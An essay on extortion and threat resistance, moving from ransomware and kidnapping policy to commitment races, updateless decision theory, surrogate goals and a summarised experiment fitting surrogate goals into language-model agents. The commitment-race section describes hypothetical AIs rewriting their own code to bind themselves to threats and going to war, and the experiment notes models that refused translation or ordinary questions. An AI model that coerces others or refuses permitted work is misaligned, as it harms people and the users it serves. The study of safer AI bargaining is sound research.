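Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data until it pays. The threat is unusually credible because the harm has already begun when the demand arrives. A ransomware gang also loses nothing by leaving the files locked, whereas C used up some of its resources when it carried out a threat. If an attack costs $20,000 to mount and the average payment is $200,000, the gang makes money as long as more than one victim in ten pays.

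Most ransomware victims now seem to refuse to pay. According to figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, and gangs collected about $820 million in 2025 (cited in Zorz 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*). The true share who paid could be higher, since victims who pay quietly are probably the least likely to be counted. But even if the figure is right, refusal at that rate hasn't made ransomware unprofitable.

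Some governments want to prohibit payment. In the United States, North Carolina and Florida already stop state and local public bodies from paying. Britain plans to go further by covering companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, as well as hospitals, schools and councils. The government consulted on the ban in January 2025 and confirmed that July that it would go ahead. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), a press release of 3 December, the measures will go into the National Security Bill, so the ban is not yet law. Medium-sized and large companies outside the ban could still pay but would have to report attacks.

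Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government has given no timetable and hasn't explained how it would enforce the ban. It also quotes James Neilson, a security executive, who says that many public bodies already have a policy of not paying and that gangs will probably turn to organisations the ban doesn't cover.

In the 1970s, Argentina's government refused to make concessions to guerrilla kidnappers, so the guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead. The companies paid, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their foreign staff, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees.

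A ban may work better against ransomware than against terrorism. The Cabinet Office says most gangs attacking Britain want money and are based in Russia. Unlike terrorists, they gain little from publicity if nobody pays. The British police can't easily arrest them, so removing the reward may be the best option. But a ban can deter gangs only if they know about it and believe victims will obey it. Jenkins had the same doubt about the American policy.

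### One victim's gain and everyone's loss

Suppose a hospital would save £5 million by paying a gang, and each payment leads to two more attacks, each costing another organisation £4 million. The hospital is better off paying, but its payment costs the others £8 million. If every victim reasons this way, they all end up worse off than if nobody had paid.

A ban on payment makes sense only if the attacks it prevents would have done more harm than the refusals do. If each further attack cost only £2 million, the hospital would save more by paying than the others lost, and a ban would leave the group worse off.

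Detotto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Brandt and Sandler that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. As a rough calculation, suppose that hostages have an 81 per cent chance of going free if their government pays and a 25 per cent chance if it refuses, as New America's figures for Europeans and Americans might suggest. Paying for one hostage then frees an average of 0.56 more people than refusing. But if governments also pay for the two or three new hostages, an average of 0.38 to 0.57 of them won't come home. If governments refuse to pay for the new hostages, the average is 1.5 to 2.25.

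So a government that pays once and then becomes strict does the most harm. A government that always pays might save about as many hostages as die in the first round of new kidnappings, though this leaves out the months that the new hostages spend in captivity and the weapons that the ransoms buy. Later rounds make the result worse, since each new concession encourages more kidnappings. If governments concede in 24 per cent of the new cases, as the ten paying countries did, one concession eventually leads to about four to ten more abductions. These figures come from different groups of hostages and assume that policy explains the whole difference in survival, so they show only how close the question might be.

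A family has no reason to do this calculation, because the next victim will almost certainly be a stranger. Governments are better placed because they deal with many kidnappings, but even a government firmly committed to refusing has a reputation that depends partly on what other targets do. According to Brandt and Sandler, a concession by one target makes kidnappers less likely to believe others who say they will never negotiate.

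Bans also distribute the losses unfairly. Detotto and colleagues mention the objection that a law against paying ransoms punishes the victim instead of the criminal. The Irish Times reported that the asset freeze could seem like a second imprisonment to families in Italy. Neilson says that a ban on ransomware payments will either make criminals of desperate victims or leave those who obey it with long and expensive disruption. The British government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use expert security services, but it hasn't offered to compensate a hospital that obeys the ban and loses its records.

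### Did anyone care less?

Kidnapping cases provide little evidence about whether callous people do better, because nearly everyone cares about their family, so there is no large group of indifferent parents to compare with the rest. In this respect, kidnapping is more like a cowbird's attack on a warbler's own young than like Alice's threat against animals. Comparing countries doesn't help either, since a government that refuses to pay ransoms may care about its citizens as much as one that pays.

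When people responded to extortion, they mostly tried to protect what they cared about. The companies in Argentina felt as obliged to negotiate for their local employees as for foreign staff, though they could have decided that local employees were not worth the money. After the Islamic State murdered its American hostages, the United States kept its policy against paying ransoms but set up new offices to recover hostages and support their families.

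In Italy, the public came to care more about kidnap victims while kidnapping was declining. Barbieri and Mete think this gave the last kidnappers more leverage, because the government feared how voters would react if a well-known victim died. The average length of a kidnapping rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s. But public concern also pushed the government into a crackdown, which an indifferent public would not have done.

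Attitudes to paying ransom have changed more clearly than concern for the captives. In the 17th and 18th centuries, people saw ransoming captives as a religious duty, and churches on the American coast regularly collected "redemption money" to free sailors from pirates. According to Jenkins, Americans now tend to see paying ransom as dishonourable and weak. In the early 1970s, the secretary of state, William Rogers, slammed his fist into his palm as he called for a "masculine policy" towards terrorists. The newer attitude resembles a K that still wants to prevent the harm but hates giving in.

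Organisations can make themselves harder to extort by having less to lose. A hospital that keeps backups of its records can refuse to pay a gang that locks them, without caring any less about its patients. Backups don't help if the gang threatens to publish stolen records. That threat would mean little to a hospital that didn't care about its patients' privacy, unless the law punished it for the leak.

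## Committing never to give in to threats

A hospital with backups can refuse a ransom because it has little to lose. K can't back up what it cares about, but it could make itself unable to give in and let C know. If C then saw no point in making the threat, K would keep its 50 units and the harm would never happen, so K would lose nothing by caring. This is the most attractive reply to the selection argument, but it depends on C finding out in time and minding the 10 units it would waste by carrying out the threat.

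### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain by giving up options. In the main example in Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

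The seller can get round the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it, pointing out that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will win nothing. A commitment therefore fails if the people who could release someone from it can be persuaded to do so. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all out costs too much.

C needs a similar device, because it has no reason to inflict the harm once K has refused. It has a reason to bind itself beforehand, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. C could stake its reputation, sign a contract, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat. It could also split the threat into small steps and carry out the first few as a lesson. In each case C tries to leave K with what Schelling calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage, like a driver who speeds up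 until he can no longer stop.

Targets can also commit themselves in advance. Some police officers write a car's number on a ticket they can't erase before they speak to the driver, so the driver gains nothing by threatening them. A time lock on a vault protects a bank's staff as well as its money, because they can't open it early under threat. Voters in a secret ballot can't prove how they voted, which makes it pointless to coerce them. Trade negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars can't give in to a threat about a third product. A severe penalty for paying blackmail protects possible victims too, according to a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum review of his later book. Governments that ban ransom payments rely on the same idea.

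These defences have to be in place before the threat. If Alice has already signed a contract to mistreat the animals unless Bob pays, his stubbornness comes too late to help them. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo it, but they may not be able to agree on how, since each way out favours one of them.

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. He imagined a society in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, the first person to make a firm offer wins. If two people bargain by letter, however, both may sign before either letter arrives and be bound to demands that can't both be met. If only some people can make binding vows, they have an advantage.

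### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs might come close to Schelling's imaginary society, because a program's source code shows what it will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing the game once. The simplest kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem in logic guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate. This works even if different people wrote the programs in different ways, and the programs never cooperate with one that defects.

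There is no equally neat answer for threats. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, two lines of reasoning seem about equally plausible:

- **K's program refuses every threat.** C reads it, sees that it has nothing to gain, and leaves K alone.
- **C's program carries out its threat whenever K refuses.** K reads it, sees that refusing would be worse, and pays.

The table shows each side's payoff, using the same figures as before: a harm of 40 to K, a cost of 10 to C and a demand for 15. K's payoff is net of any harm it suffers.

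| | K's program refuses | K's program pays |
|---|---|---|
| C's program threatens, and means it | C 40, K 10 | C 65, K 35 |
| C's program makes no threat | C 50, K 50 | C 50, K 50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both want the proof to succeed. Here, C wants the top right outcome and K wants the bottom left one. Both outcomes are stable, because neither side would gain by changing its own program alone. Each side can learn what the other will do by reading its code, but that doesn't settle which of them should have adapted to the other.

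The two positions also differ in how each side gains. K never gains directly from refusing, which leaves it 25 worse off in the top row and makes no difference in the bottom one. It gains only if C notices and responds. C gains directly from a threat whenever it meets a K that pays. So if neither side could read the other, C might still do well by making threats, but K would have no reason to refuse a threat it believed.

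If only one side can read the other, the advantage may go to the side that can be read. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, some argue that if an AI could predict people perfectly but people couldn't predict the AI, the people would have the advantage. They could bind themselves and know that the AI would see it, but the AI couldn't show them that it had bound itself. This assumes that people can bind themselves at all, which Schelling found to be the hard part.

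### Commitment races

If whoever commits first wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes this race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that look only at future consequences and ignore how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

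An agent effectively commits first if it does so before learning what its rival has done, even if the rival acted years earlier. The rival's action then can't influence its choice. Each agent therefore gains by committing while it still knows very little. If two agents do this without knowing what the other has done, the outcome may be disastrous for both, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels.

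Kokotajlo's example involves two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. The first thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's solution gives. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and the first AI has no use for more than 6. Nash's solution gives each AI 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 3.75 and the second 6.25, or 62.5 per cent of the most each could hope for. Each insists on what it sees as fair, so their demands add up to 11.25 and they go to war over the difference, though neither set out to extort anything.

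Such a war would be worse if the AIs cared about people, because each could then hurt the other by hurting people. Kokotajlo remarks that we might end up wishing we had built a paperclip maximiser.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that any intelligent agent would see the danger and choose a more sensible commitment. He replies that agents would do better as a group by thinking for longer, but each would still gain by committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do it by rewriting its own code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

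Later attempts to dismiss the problem of commitment races have run into difficulties. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author's revised claim is only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

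In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky had already suggested that an agent handle such overlaps by accepting less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair deal would have given it. In the example, the second AI would get slightly under 5 units, the first AI's idea of the second's fair share, and the first would get slightly under 3.75. They would waste about 1.25 units instead of fighting over all 10. The second AI couldn't do better by claiming that fairness entitled it to 7 units, because it would still get slightly under 5. *Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a formal model in which each player has its own set of outcomes that it regards as fair.

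Yudkowsky takes each side's idea of fairness as given, and admits that the method for arriving at one is still "magical". His rule doesn't help K once C has made a threat. It forbids giving in to blackmail, since any payment would leave K worse off, and C better off, than an even split would.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Kokotajlo's agents get into trouble partly because they make a new decision each time they are threatened. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a rational agent should instead follow the rule that would have been best to have all along. Updateless decision theory is one such theory.

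A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. The driver is very good at telling whether people are lying. A man who decides afresh once he is in town would have no reason to pay, so the driver leaves him in the desert. A man who follows the best rule would pay, so he gets the lift.

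By the same reasoning, K should refuse to pay even after C has made the threat. If C can predict K, K's willingness to pay makes the threat worthwhile, so a K that would pay at that point would have received more threats to begin with. An agent that makes each decision afresh also has trouble making threats of its own, since it can't commit to carrying them out. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, its targets might be able to ignore its threats.

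Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, concludes that sufficiently intelligent agents probably won't threaten each other or get into commitment races. On his view, K should refuse even if C has made itself as unresponsive as a stone with "Threat" written on it, because such stones exist only if someone expects them to work.

A reader objected that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, so extorters have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that drivers should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected drivers to swerve. That seems right, but K then has to work out which kind of boulder it is facing.

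Another reader made the more basic objection that C can also choose its rule in advance, and "always carry out the threat, whatever K's policy is" has the same appeal for C as "never pay" has for K. Cooperation among potential targets might favour K, but other factors might favour C. Samin's readers also asked for a formal version of the theory that would imply his conclusions, and one recalled hearing that this was still an open problem.

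Defenders of these theories don't claim that the theories make agents generous. An agent that follows the best rule keeps a promise only if doing so gets it more of what it wants. If the man in the desert could fool the driver, the best rule for him would be to promise and not pay. The theories also don't imply that an agent should refuse every threat. Their recommendation depends on whom the agent expects to meet. If most of the people who threatened K would carry out their threats whatever K did, and nobody would become such a person in order to profit from K, the best rule would be to pay.

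### Telling threats from offers

Someone committed to refusing threats must also recognize them. Anyone who ignored the warning "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" would lose the house. The reader who gave this example applied a test much like the definition of a threat used so far. By that test, the lender isn't making a threat, because repossessing the house gets its money back.

Samin agreed, but added a second test, that nobody has shaped the other side's interests in order to extract the payment. Suppose Alice buys an egg farm only because it will make caging hens profitable for her, so that Bob will have to pay her to stop. She would now gain by carrying out her warning, so she passes the first test but fails the second. To apply the second test, Bob has to know why she bought the farm. Kokotajlo's agents would pay every time, because they ignore how a situation came about.

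Laws also pose a problem for agents who refuse to give in to threats. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is technically extortion if a selfish person would otherwise have walked past, though it could also count as trade. Most people accept such laws for the same practical reason that they accept retaliation. Samin suggested that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. A reader replied that the state has a good reason to punish anyway, because other people are watching.

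Refusing too many offers can also leave K worse off. Suppose a farmer cages hens for profit and would stop for 15 units, and stopping is worth 40 to K. If K mistakes this offer for a threat and refuses, it misses a net gain of 25. Mistaking a threat for an offer would lose it only 15, at least until others learn that K pays.

### Refusing some of the time

K can pay some of the time instead of always or never. Samin takes a rule from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and applies it to an ultimatum game over 10 units. Suppose 5 units each is fair, and the proposer wants to keep 6. If the responder always accepts, people will keep making such offers, but always refusing leaves both players with nothing over a difference of one unit. Under the rule, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages just under 5 units and would have done better by making a fair offer.

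| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

The responder can lower its chance of accepting a little further for greedier offers, so that the proposer does worse the more it asks for. One reader thought of a simpler rule, in which the responder accepts an offer of 4 units out of 10 with a 40 per cent chance, an offer of 3 with a 30 per cent chance, and so on. That rule also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but it turns down half of all fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an honest disagreement over one unit ruins only about one deal in six.

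The rule is harder to apply when the proposer can make a second offer. Suppose the responder rolls a die to decide whether to accept the first offer and, after refusing it, will accept only an even split. The proposer can then start by trying to keep 9 of the 10 units. The responder accepts this five times in nine, and otherwise they split evenly, so the proposer averages 7.2 units and the responder 2.8. Samin's solution is to refuse every offer until the proposer won't improve it, and only then roll the die. But people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer, such as a disappointing deal elsewhere, and one reader could see no way to allow for this without becoming exploitable.

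The rule also applies to C's threat. If K pays with probability q, C gains 15 when K pays and loses 10 when K refuses, so the threat is profitable only if q is above 40 per cent. K can therefore pay just under 40 per cent of the time without giving C a reason to threaten it. If C makes the threat anyway, K loses about 30 on average, compared with 40 if it always refuses. In general, q must be below c/(c + d) to deter the threat, where d is the demand and c is what C loses by carrying out the threat. If C lost nothing by carrying it out, any chance of K paying would make the threat profitable.

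This works only against an extorter that would carry out its threat. A bluffer loses nothing when K refuses, so any chance of payment gives it a reason to try. The rule also doesn't fully protect K's influence. If C made the threat anyway, it would break even on average, but K would hand over an average of 6 units each time. C also has to believe that K will follow the die roll. If K secretly paid every time, threatening it would be profitable, and a government that openly rolled dice over hostages would face an outcry. One reader suggested that a public record of how someone had responded to past threats might work instead.

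### Who can afford to refuse

K's choice in a single case depends on how likely C is to carry out the threat. K loses 15 units if it pays. If it refuses, it loses nothing if C is bluffing and 40 if C isn't, so K does better to refuse only if the chance that C carries out the threat is below 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with how much K would lose from the harm, if C demands 15 units each time.

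| What the harm is worth to K | K should refuse if the chance of harm is below | Average loss from refusing if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any chance | 2 |
| 20 | 75% | 4 |
| 40 | 37.5% | 8 |
| 100 | 15% | 20 |
| 200 | 7.5% | 40 |

Refusing a threat carries a larger expected loss for people with more at stake. If there is a one-in-five chance that C carries out the threat, someone who values the harm at 40 does better to refuse, while someone who values it at 100 does better to give in.

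A greedier extorter would change these figures. If C asked each K for the amount Nash's formula gives, it would demand 45 units from a K that valued the harm at 100, and that K should refuse unless the chance was above 45 per cent. So an extorter who asks for more gives the victim more reason to refuse. But C can't demand more than the 50 units K has, however much K cares. A K that valued the harm at 1,000 would do better to hand over all 50 if the chance was above 5 per cent.

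The difference remains when we think in terms of policies, because refusal won't deter everyone. Some extorters won't have heard of K's policy, some won't believe it, and some will have bound themselves first. Suppose each demand is for 15 units. If the harm is worth 40 to K, refusing is better than paying only if K suffers fewer than three executed threats for every eight demands it would have faced as a payer. If the harm is worth 200, the limit is fewer than three for every forty. People who care most about preventing a harm therefore have the least reason to bind themselves never to pay.

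The Ks that would suffer most if a threat were carried out may also find it hardest to convince anyone that they won't give in. C can believe that a mildly concerned K will refuse, because refusing would do that K little harm. To be believed, a K that would suffer terribly needs a commitment it can't undo, or an evolved stubbornness like that of the hard bargainers, and C may still test whether it holds.

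An agent known to refuse threats can therefore keep both its values and its money, but refusing is easier for some than for others. Suppose that everyone who cares about animals can choose whether to refuse. Those who care a little will refuse and keep their resources, while those who care a great deal will more often pay and lose theirs. Extortion could then reduce the influence of strong concern relative to mild concern, even though nobody's values had changed and everyone could have refused. Those with the most at stake could instead give C something else to threaten, as proposals for surrogate goals suggest.

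## Surrogate goals: giving an agent a harmless target for threats

Besides refusing C's demand, K could stop caring about the threatened harm, or it could start caring about something else as well, so that C can threaten that instead.

### Ceasing to care

If K stopped caring, it would keep its 50 units but, like Bob's indifferent trustee, would have no reason to spend them on preventing the harm. By its present values, K does better to keep caring, even if ten rounds of extortion leave it with only about 17 units. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann argues more generally that agents usually lose by changing their goals, because they will then work for the wrong things.

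The exception is when K would refuse to give in to the threat and C would carry it out. If C mistreats animals only because K cares about them, the animals might be better off if K didn't care.

K could also limit how bad it considers any harm to be. Baumann mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong to cut off an agent's utility at a certain level, which would limit the size of threats. If K counted any harm as at most 20 units, C would gain 5 units by Nash's formula instead of 15, and would have no reason to threaten anything worse. But K would then treat a harm of 200 as no worse than a harm of 20, and wouldn't give up even one extra unit to prevent the larger one.

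### Burning money instead of running advertisements

A surrogate goal is a goal added to draw threats away from what someone really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats adopts a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter can then threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening to kill, and carrying out that threat kills nobody.

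People can't easily choose to hate a platinum sphere, but Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at the burning of flags or holy books might work like a surrogate goal, since it draws attacks towards a symbol and away from the country or religion itself. It should be easier to give a surrogate goal to an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and an AI agent makes Bob's decisions.

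1. Without a surrogate goal, Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves.
2. Before Alice makes any threat, Bob tells his agent to mind $100 of her money being burned exactly as much as $100 spent on advertising against him. He also makes sure that Alice knows this.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn $100. This threat is as likely to work as the first one, and would cost her the same if it failed.
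4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have done before. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business doesn't suffer.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $400 and be worth $400 to Alice, that the advertising would cost Bob $1,000, and that the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
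| The agent gives in (70%) | Alice +$400, Bob −$400 | Alice +$400, Bob −$400 |
| The agent refuses (30%) | Alice −$100, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$100, Bob $0 |
| Average | Alice +$250, Bob −$580 | Alice +$250, Bob −$280 |

Bob is $300 better off on average. The main advantage over a commitment never to pay is that Alice loses nothing, whereas that commitment would leave her worse off and give her a reason to resist it.

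### The extorter's leverage

Bob still loses $280 on average, and Alice still gains $250. Baumann says a surrogate goal doesn't stop people from losing resources to extortion, or stop a malicious agent from gaining power through it.

The same is true of C and K. If K's agent would give up 40 units to prevent a surrogate harm that C would have to spend 10 units to cause, C still ends up with 65 units and K with 35. Repeated threats shrink K's holdings as fast as before, so the selection pressure against the agent that cares remains. The surrogate goal changes only the result of a failed negotiation. C is left with 40 units, as before, but K has 50 and the harm it originally cared about doesn't happen.

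A badly chosen surrogate goal would make the selection pressure worse. Making a platinum sphere is legal and murder is not, so an extorter might find the sphere a more attractive threat. If C lost only 2 units by causing the surrogate harm, rather than the 10 it would lose by causing the original harm, it would gain 19 units from K instead of 15. If C lost more than 10, it would do better with the original threat. Baumann therefore wants surrogate threats to be exactly as attractive as the originals, which is difficult because the price of platinum may change and different extorters have different means. He suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation.

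Surrogate goals might weaken selection in a different way. Someone who dreads executed threats more than losing money has a reason to stop caring about what is threatened, or to leave their money to an heir who doesn't care about it. A surrogate goal removes that reason, but not the financial reason to stop caring.

Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose violation would be good. For example, Bob's agent could learn to hate Alice giving money to an animal shelter. If Alice threatened to donate and the agent refused her demand, she would have to help animals to carry out her threat. The agent would need to object to such donations only when they were part of a threat, or it would try to stop ordinary ones too. Baumann thinks this version is particularly fragile.

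### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is often hard to tell whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement, because that depends on what would have happened without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play a game of chicken or give each of them $5. Whether they are better off with the money depends on how they would have played.

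A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the original bargaining would have produced. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines it formally as a transformation *f* of the parties' strategies such that, for every combination of strategies *p* they might have used, each party does at least as well under *f(p)* as under *p*. Bob's surrogate goal meets this condition if Alice switches to the new threat. If his agent would have given in, both are as well off as before, and if it would have refused, Alice is as well off and Bob is better off. This can be established without knowing that the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time.

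*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the same idea to the game of chicken. The two players first sign a contract. Each then secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the contract determines what they must do.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
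| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra points come from a third option in the original game, in which the second player concedes and gets nothing while the first gets 8. The second player would never choose this without the contract, which lets the players use it and share the 8 points. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player should still prefer whatever they would have preferred in the original game. They should therefore play the same way and do at least as well.

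The contract reduces the harm from a collision but doesn't eliminate it. If both players write "dare", a lottery makes them really collide with probability 5/12. If collisions were harmless, both would dare more often, and they could no longer be sure that the contract left them better off.

Without the third option, however, the players could avoid wasting the loss from a collision. They could agree never to collide and instead to pay an outsider 24 points whenever both write "dare", then sell the right to this payment in advance. If each player dares one time in six, which is an equilibrium of the game, the right is worth two-thirds of a point. Selling it at that price would raise the players' combined average from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could get.

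Wars could work in a similar way. DiGiovanni describes AIs that bargain as they otherwise would, but simulate a war if they can't agree and accept its result. Nobody would die, but the stronger side would still win, so it would keep its leverage. Human precedents include single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors of North America won honour by touching an enemy.

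### Language models with a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which people then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys an entry in its directory. A second version of each scenario replaces the ordinary threat with a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a third uses a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

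Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, so the experiments give little evidence of how the models behave without those instructions.

They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat burned money like money spent on hurting the user.
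- **Fine-tuning.** This means training a finished model further on new examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios, mostly by pairing threats to burn money with answers to the matching ordinary threats, and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** In one conversation, the model decides whether someone is threatening to burn money. In a second, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. In a third, it responds to the rewritten threat without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
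- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This is the same, except that the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting and tested it on the other 30.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers and compared how often the altered model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one. They measured error as the average squared difference between these two probabilities, so an error of 0.001 would mean a typical difference of about three percentage points.

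They also tested the model in 1,216 situations where it could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A good surrogate goal should not change the model's behavior there.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points, or over 10 if the model doesn't reason first |
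| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method worked about equally well with and without the fine-tuned translator. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate, so only 55 of its 101 scenarios produced answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting changed the responses to ordinary threats and made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of the tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. On a test of truthfulness, only prompting lowered scores, and only for a few models. With the surrogate-goal prompt, GPT-4 refused far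 more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects. It also addresses a problem with the simple prompt, under which a model may be less willing to give in to a surrogate threat because it knows its user won't really suffer.

No threatener took part in the experiments, so they can't show whether Alice would switch to burning money. The models were about two years old when the paper appeared, and newer ones might follow a simple prompt better. In the scenarios, the model could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertising with advertising of its own, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to a burned banknote would be.

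### Will the threatener switch?

What Alice threatens depends on what she believes Bob's agent cares about. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the surrogate goal is fake and that the agent would never give in to save her banknotes. In the earlier example, her new threat would work 63 per cent of the time instead of 70 and earn her $215 on average instead of $250, so she would go back to threatening to advertise.

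DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners for this risk by letting a cheap surrogate threat count as much as an expensive ordinary one. In this example, burning about $5 would have to count as much as $100 of advertising. If Alice's doubts rose above about 11 per cent, she would prefer advertising even to a surrogate threat that cost her nothing to carry out.

Bob's agent also has a reason to hide its new goal, since anyone who learns of it can use it against the agent. Baumann therefore suggests announcing a surrogate goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI from the start. If Alice doesn't believe the agent has this goal, she makes the ordinary threat and the agent responds as it would have before, so Bob is no worse off.

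If the two threats are exactly equal, though, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice then ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps because she didn't understand it, his agent would refuse more often and he would suffer more advertising. DiGiovanni's version avoids this by instead making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

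*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* raises the further problem that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is. Alice is Bob's competitor, so the advertising might win her some customers. If it earned back $60, its net cost to her would be $40, and she would rather advertise than burn $100. Bob's agent has no easy way to find out how much the advertising would earn her.

Alice could also threaten to carry out both the surrogate harm and a murder. Baumann recommends a surrogate harm that can grow without limit, such as a platinum sphere that the threatened agent considers worse the bigger it is. An extorter who wants a larger threat can then enlarge the sphere instead of adding a murder.

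Surrogate goals are harder to use when several people care about the same thing. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals, she puts pressure on both Bob and Dana. If Bob's surrogate goal concerns burned money and Dana's concerns platinum, Alice may do better to threaten the animals, because one threat affects them both. Bob and Dana could share a surrogate goal, but then Bob might also have to respond to threats that would otherwise have targeted something only Dana cares about. Baumann proposes that people's surrogate goals overlap exactly as much as their real ones do, but he doesn't know how everyone could agree on this.

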